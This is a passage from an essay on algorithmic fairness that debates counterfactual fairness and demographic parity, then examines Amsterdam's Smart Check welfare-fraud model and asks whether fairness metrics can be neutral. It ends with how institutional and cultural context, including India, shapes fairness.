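Silva was answering Rosenblatt and Witter, who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to equal selection rates. Half of their argument is fairly simple. In the standard models, background factors such as ability are independent of group. A prediction that depends only on those factors must therefore have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.

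For the other half, they take any system that satisfies demographic parity and declare its prediction to be the background factor. The prediction qualifies because it is independent of group, and a system that reports it is counterfactually fair by construction.

Silva accepts the first half for the basic criterion and the simplest diagrams, but not for more complicated diagrams or for the version with unfair paths. He rejects the second half because it treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. His counterexample is a system that scores people by how far above or below their own group's average they are. If test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups, and average 1300 in Ana's group and 1400 in Ben's, the system satisfies demographic parity.

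Consider someone in Ana's group who scores 1400, one standard deviation above average. If people would keep their rank in the other group, she would have scored 1500 there, still one standard deviation above average, and the system treats her fairly. But if a person's score in one group wouldn't help predict their score in the other, her expected score there would be 1400, that group's average, and the system's prediction for her would probably have been lower. No experiment can show which is true, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

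Rosenblatt and Witter had acknowledged that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else supplies the causal model. Their result applies to a designer who can choose the model. So Silva is right that the two criteria differ, but the result still matters for audits. A company whose system satisfies demographic parity can draw a causal diagram under which the system is counterfactually fair, and a critic may be able to draw another that fits the same data but makes the system unfair by that criterion, so an auditor has to ask for reasons to believe the company's diagram.

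Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law-school data and two other datasets. Two simple methods that rescale each group's results to match the overall distribution did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than Rosenblatt and Witter's versions of the three approaches in the 2017 paper. The two methods also kept everyone's rank within their own group, which the others did not. Silva objects that one of these versions was not the original method. The 2017 paper had proposed using only information that race and sex do not affect, whereas Rosenblatt and Witter used everything except race and sex.

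Silva gives more weight to the worry that a fair prediction may not help the person who gets it. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to default, even if the lender's model does not account for the prejudice. Silva answers that a higher risk is not a certainty and that society could share the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Without such support, a lender that adopts the formula leaves the borrower in debt if the business fails.

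### Whether race can be changed on its own

All these calculations assume that one can change a person's race and work out the consequences. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he were white and a 95% chance if he were African American, with all his other characteristics the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann considers this approach a conceptual mistake. According to the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), which discusses her criticism, the approach reduces race to skin color or physical type, when race is a social construct that also shapes the other characteristics.

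Counterfactual fairness avoids part of this problem because it also changes whatever race affects, but it still has to separate race from its effects. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, cite a 2020 paper by Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu for the objection that race is not a variable one can turn on or off, because it is embedded in complex social structures. If living in a segregated neighborhood is part of what it means to be Black in America, rather than a result of being Black, a diagram with an arrow from race to neighborhood is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter report a similar worry from Kasirzadeh and Smart, who concluded in 2021 that counterfactual fairness may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

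The Berkeley diagram has a version of this difficulty. A committee could respond to the sex marked on an application form, but ticking a box doesn't make anyone prefer one subject to another. In the arrow from sex to department, "sex" must mean something else, such as upbringing, although the diagram uses the same word for both.

Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They use "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, researchers have randomized the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Silva adds that the difficulty of changing every aspect of race together does not rule out individual aspects as causes.

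He also quotes a barbed remark that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in saying that neither affects SAT scores. Such an interest may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't refute it.

The name experiments are a good answer when the dispute is about how an employer reacts to an application. They give much less support to the law-school model, which has to estimate what a student's grades would have been if the student had grown up as a member of another race. No one has an experiment for that, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest in this case.

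*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by keeping each person's race fixed and asking what different starting conditions would explain a different outcome. On the same law-school data, its criteria can lead to different conclusions about which models to use.

### Evidence in a society without injustice

Loi and colleagues propose a counterfactual that changes the society instead of the person. They compare two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from past crime records, while the other responds to reported violent crimes using cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more officers to minority neighborhoods, and both would probably send fewer if those neighborhoods had a different racial makeup, so counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between them. Yet Loi and colleagues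 think most people would find the predictive system less fair.

They explain that past crime records predict future crime largely because segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime in certain places. Without that history, the records would lose much of their value as evidence, whereas a video of an assault would still be evidence of an assault. They therefore test whether evidence would keep its force in a similar society without structural injustice. Some crime records would pass, such as those for a busy station, where crowds attract pickpockets in any society. Officials may still use evidence that fails, but they should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom.

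The test requires a view of what a just society would be like and why crime is concentrated where it is, though it doesn't require anyone to imagine a person of another race. People who disagree about the causes of crime will apply it differently. The test can also give a different answer from counterfactual fairness. An entrance exam that measures reading and reasoning would probably still predict law-school grades in a just society, so the test might allow Ana's 1300 as evidence, even though the college's own model predicts that she would have scored 1400 in Ben's group.

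## Can a fairness metric be neutral?

Most people who study fairness metrics accept that choosing between them involves a value judgment, but they disagree about whether the formulas themselves are neutral. Some think the formulas are neutral and only the choice between them is political. Others think the formulas contain values too, and a few think it is a mistake to look for fairness in a formula at all.

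An experiment in Amsterdam is a good test of these views because the city chose a metric openly, gave its reasons, tried to satisfy it and let journalists examine the results.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how Dutch officials who relied on an algorithm had already wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

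Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It gave each new application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out sex, nationality and age. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean a refusal. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

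The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
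| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city decided to equalize the false positive share:

P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G = A) = P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G = B)

D = 1 means a flag, and Y = 0 means the application did not need investigating. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that this harm should fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mainly about the model's efficiency.

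By the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The data scientists reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. Each of those 40 could count as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. If the applicants without problems then count as 0.83 in the Western group and 1.25 in the non-Western group, problems make up half the weighted cases in both groups. A model trained on this data is less likely to treat facts correlated with nationality as signs of a problem.

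Reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive shares, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked at, between full-time parents and other applicants. The theorems rule out equality on every measure for an imperfect model, but they don't imply that every improvement on one measure makes another worse. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it compares this pattern to whack-a-mole and says the mathematics guarantees it. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. A perfect model would have flagged exactly those people, closing both gaps in error rates and cutting the gap in flags from 18 points to 13.

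Before the pilot, the city announced in the national algorithm register at overheid.nl that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then used the model on live applications from June to August 2023. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and the investigators found problems at about the same rate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

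### The case for a neutral formula

Much of this case supports the view that the formula itself is neutral. A false positive share is one count divided by another, so an official who wants more investigations and an activist who wants none will both get 13.7% from the same table. The city also failed its own test twice, which would be odd if the metric only reflected what the city wanted to find.

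Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make the best argument for this position in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. People who discriminate may lie about their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the algorithm again, inspect the data it learned from, and see which outcome its developers told it to predict. If a college wants both high first-year grades and more minority students, an algorithm can show how much of one the college would have to give up to get more of the other. The college then has to say which trade it prefers. On this view, the calculation is neutral and makes the college's political preference harder to hide.

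Kleinberg and colleagues say this would depend on the law making developers keep their data and records. They also call it "naïve – even dangerous" to equate "algorithmic" with "objective".

Amsterdam's experience supports part of their argument. To judge its model, the city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody could have seen this pattern by reading individual files. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

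A shared calculation can also help opponents reach a settlement. Ochigame describes the 1706 negotiations over the union of England and Scotland, in which the English agreed to compensate Scottish stakeholders for higher future taxes. They used a compound-interest calculation to set the sum at £398,085 and 10 shillings.

A formula is neutral only while its letters stand for nothing in particular. Until then, the same equation could describe faulty light bulbs from two factories. It becomes a fairness metric, and stops being neutral, when someone says what the letters mean and claims that equality between the two sides would be fair. In Amsterdam, Y recorded whether city staff had considered an application "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. G could stand for nationality or sex, but the city never used it for parenthood.

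The claim about visible trade-offs has a similar limit, because a calculation shows only the trade-offs that someone has decided to measure. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, for example, Moon and Guha (2026) study public agencies that serve people in order of need. They find that two ways of stating a gap can lead to very different conclusions as resources shrink.

Suppose an agency has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. It serves the neediest 100 first, and 80 of them are from A and 20 from B. When it can't serve everyone at the same level of need, it draws lots.

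| Places available | Group A served | Group B served | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 58% | 52% | 6 points | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4 |

An agency that tracked only the difference between the groups' chances of getting help would conclude that the cuts had not affected fairness. Someone in group B might well disagree, because their chance of getting help is a quarter of the other group's.

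Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that officials can state their values in advance. The argument comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values in the abstract, and that they discover what they care about only by choosing between particular policies. This partly supports Kleinberg and colleagues, since a set of models with known effects gives officials particular policies to choose between. But someone has to present officials with that choice. Narayanan reports that algorithms for allocating donated organs have prioritized getting the most benefit from each organ over considerations such as what patients deserve, seemingly without much public awareness or debate.

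### Values in the definition

Narayanan argued in a 2018 conference tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, that different people, such as the judge and the defendant in the COMPAS dispute, have different questions about fairness and need different definitions to answer them.

Amsterdam's criterion measures how much needless investigation a group suffers as a whole, which neither of them would ask about. In the data behind the table, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong. The criterion allows this gap because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group,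 including the people whose applications did have problems. Whether a blameless applicant's risk should depend on how many others in the group are blameless is a moral question, and choosing this denominator means taking a position on it.

The effect would be smaller among ordinary applicants, most of whom don't need investigating. If 5% of one group and 10% of another needed investigating, a false positive share of 10% in each group would mean false positive rates of 10.5% and 11.1%.

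The criterion also carries a value judgment, because it measures whether the burden is equal between groups and ignores how large it is. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 3% of one group and 4% of another, and a model wrongly flags 20% of both. The model satisfies the criterion and the caseworkers do not, even though the model wrongly flags both groups far more often. Amsterdam also wanted fewer investigations, but it had to check that separately.

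In *Measurement and Fairness*, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explain why fairness metrics can conflict. Social scientists who want to measure something they can't observe, such as creditworthiness, have to choose a stand-in and argue that it is a good one. Fairness is even harder to measure, because people who understand the word still disagree about what it requires. If two metrics give opposite results, each may therefore be a good measure of a different idea of fairness.

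In *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), Ben Green and Lily Hu had similarly criticized the field for treating a dispute about justice as a problem of stating a mathematical condition and then satisfying it.

This position explains why people who agree on every number can go on arguing. It has more trouble explaining why people with opposed values often find the same calculation useful, as Hunter and Schmidt's two kinds of individualist did with regression lines. Narayanan restates a helpful view from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that metrics are at best diagnostics that may alert people to discrimination, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Someone who uses the false positive share as a warning sign only has to believe that a gap might matter. Amsterdam went further by changing its model until the gap closed and taking the result as a reason to proceed.

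### Deciding that a system has failed

Even people who agree on a metric have to decide when a system has failed it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

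Amsterdam's officials faced this kind of decision at the end of the pilot, which had covered nearly 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from each sex and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of 22%. If sex made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, although he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Groot Wassink thought he could not justify continuing. Even if they had agreed about every figure, they could still have disagreed about whether keeping a biased model was worse than abandoning a fair one.

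Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to someone else. Many data scientists see their work this way: the model supplies a score and officials choose the threshold. Rudner had anticipated the reply and answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability is right. Smart Check is an example of how it can be wrong. More than half of the cases it learned from needed investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. A score of 0.56 therefore could not mean a 56% risk for an ordinary applicant, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low as a result.

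Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In one of its examples, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. A researcher who classifies an unclear slide risks either reporting cancer that isn't there or missing cancer that is, and the two errors have different consequences for public health. The Amsterdam caseworkers who labeled past applications faced a similar choice when a file was unclear, and every metric the city computed relied on their labels.

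In later work, Douglas argued that values may help decide how much evidence to demand but must not take the place of evidence. For example, an official may reasonably stop a pilot on fairly weak evidence because needless investigations do harm, but should not conclude that a model is biased just because they dislike algorithms.

Researchers can study the costs of error. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simulation showed that New York could in principle jail 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime. Almost anyone would consider that an improvement, however they weigh liberty against safety, but it doesn't settle how many people a court should jail. Narayanan describes a study of that question in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers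 implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it.

### From the algorithm to the institution

If Stevenson and Mayson are right, the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about how to share out detentions that should not have happened. Narayanan asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap. Locking people up for crimes they might commit would still need a justification, and so would using scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Fairness metrics compare people with each other, so they can't detect a wrong that the state does to everyone.

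Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, made this kind of objection in March 2022, when it told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate", because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The objection was not about how the algorithm treated men compared with women, or Dutch people compared with migrants, so reweighting could not have addressed it.

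Andrew Selbst and colleagues call this kind of omission the "framing trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Researchers study the fairness of the algorithm alone, although the people and institutions around it also determine the outcome. Narayanan gives an example from Kentucky, where judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more in response to risk scores than judges in racially mixed cities did. White defendants therefore gained more overall, although Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this. Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is in effect a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system.

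Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one program that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score considerably. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid work in shops and call centers, so the indignity of being scored this way falls mainly on poorer people. No metric computed on a single product can detect that disparity, because the product's data doesn't include applicants for better jobs.

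Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) traces some of these blind spots to antidiscrimination law, which tends to focus on a single culprit and on one trait at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city about considering traits one at a time. Correcting for nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and correcting for that might leave out migrant women in certain postal codes. The city could compute its metric for smaller and smaller groups, but it would soon have too few people in each to tell bias from chance.

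Ochigame sees the narrowing of the debate as a deliberate strategy. In the 1970s the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac faced a proposed legal ban on its scorecards. It presented statistical scoring as objective, avoided the ban, and helped make scoring the accepted way for lenders to show that they complied with the law. The debate no longer included whether anyone should score borrowers at all.

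There is also some evidence about what researchers focus on when they study fairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences. Nineteen of the engineering reviews treated fairness as a formal property of a system, while the researchers found that the question of which metrics were used did not apply to the human-sciences studies. The contrast partly reflects how they chose the studies, since criticism of engineers' approaches was one of the criteria for the human-sciences set. It also doesn't show that the formulas caused engineers to neglect institutions.

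The institutional critics still need metrics. The Kentucky finding is a comparison of release rates between groups, the same calculation used for demographic parity, applied to courts instead of software. That suggests people are applying the formulas in the wrong place, which is a narrower complaint than a category error. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements to algorithms delay deeper reform.

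Giving up on an algorithm also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the institution. After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on the caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

### Origins, and American metrics in India

Knowing where a metric came from can remove a bad reason for trusting it, though it does not settle whether the metric is good. Many people rely on the 80% threshold because they assume that experts derived it. Its origin shows that they didn't, although 80% might still be a sensible figure. A metric's origin also gives some idea of the conditions its formula depends on, and so of where it might fail.

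Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues looked for such failures in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on 36 interviews and a study of how organizations were using algorithms in India. They found that common assumptions about data often did not hold there. About half the population had no internet access, and the people left out were mainly women, rural communities and Indigenous groups. Members of a household might share a phone, so that several people looked like one customer. Apps that map dangerous areas for women relied on reports from better-off users, who marked Dalit and Muslim neighborhoods as unsafe. (Dalits are members of the castes that others once treated as untouchable.)

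If a dataset left some people out, the formulas for equal opportunity and predictive parity would still give correct results for the people in it, but they would not measure anything about the people missing from it. A lender could satisfy both metrics even if most poor women had no record it could score.

The choice of groups is harder too. Caste, religion, sex, class and ethnicity all matter in India, often in combination, and a surname can reveal several of them. According to Bian and You, most existing fairness measures handle only one attribute, usually with two values. The data may also omit the attribute. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) point out that group metrics need sensitive data that the law may forbid organizations to collect, a problem in Europe as much as in India.

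Which adjustments seem normal also depends on a country's laws. India reserves a share of places in government jobs and public universities for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and often sets a lower qualifying mark for them. The US Congress banned different cutoff scores by race in hiring in 1991. An engineer who treats one cutoff for everyone as the neutral starting point, and any departure from it as an intervention, is following American law rather than mathematics.

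Sambasivan and colleagues don't think adding caste to a list of protected attributes would be enough. They warn that adapting models to India can be "window dressing" when a model's builders are far removed from the people it harms. Their interviews can't show how common each problem is, and American data also leaves people out. But the interviews do show that a formula that is correct everywhere can still be a poor test of fairness in a particular place.

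### Objectivity without neutrality

A finding of bias may be more than an opinion even if values affect the definition of the metric, the data and the standard of evidence. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova defends a similar position about research on well-being in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018). A study that links a policy to higher well-being makes what she calls a mixed claim. The claim is empirical, but one of its terms, well-being, depends on a view about what is good for people. She thinks such claims can be objective if researchers make the value assumptions explicit, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those the research affects.

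"Smart Check is biased against women" is a mixed claim in this sense, and Amsterdam did fairly well by her standard. The city stated its criterion and explained it. The criterion assumes that a needless investigation harms people, which is hardly controversial. It also assumes that the harm should fall equally on groups, which is more controversial, and the city could have discussed this assumption more widely.

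The city's record on consultation is mixed. It used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the Participation Council's comments, but it went ahead after that council told it to stop. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She felt the city was informing her and her colleagues rather than asking them. Narayanan would leave questions like this to democratic politics instead of scholarship. A democratic decision has more authority than a data scientist's preference, but it also leaves minorities dependent on majority opinion, which antidiscrimination law exists partly to prevent.

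Consultation may not produce agreement either. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. Even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. According to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect.

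De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city could use the same formula to check that algorithm for bias. A false positive would then be someone offered help they didn't qualify for, and the city would have much less reason to spread such errors evenly.
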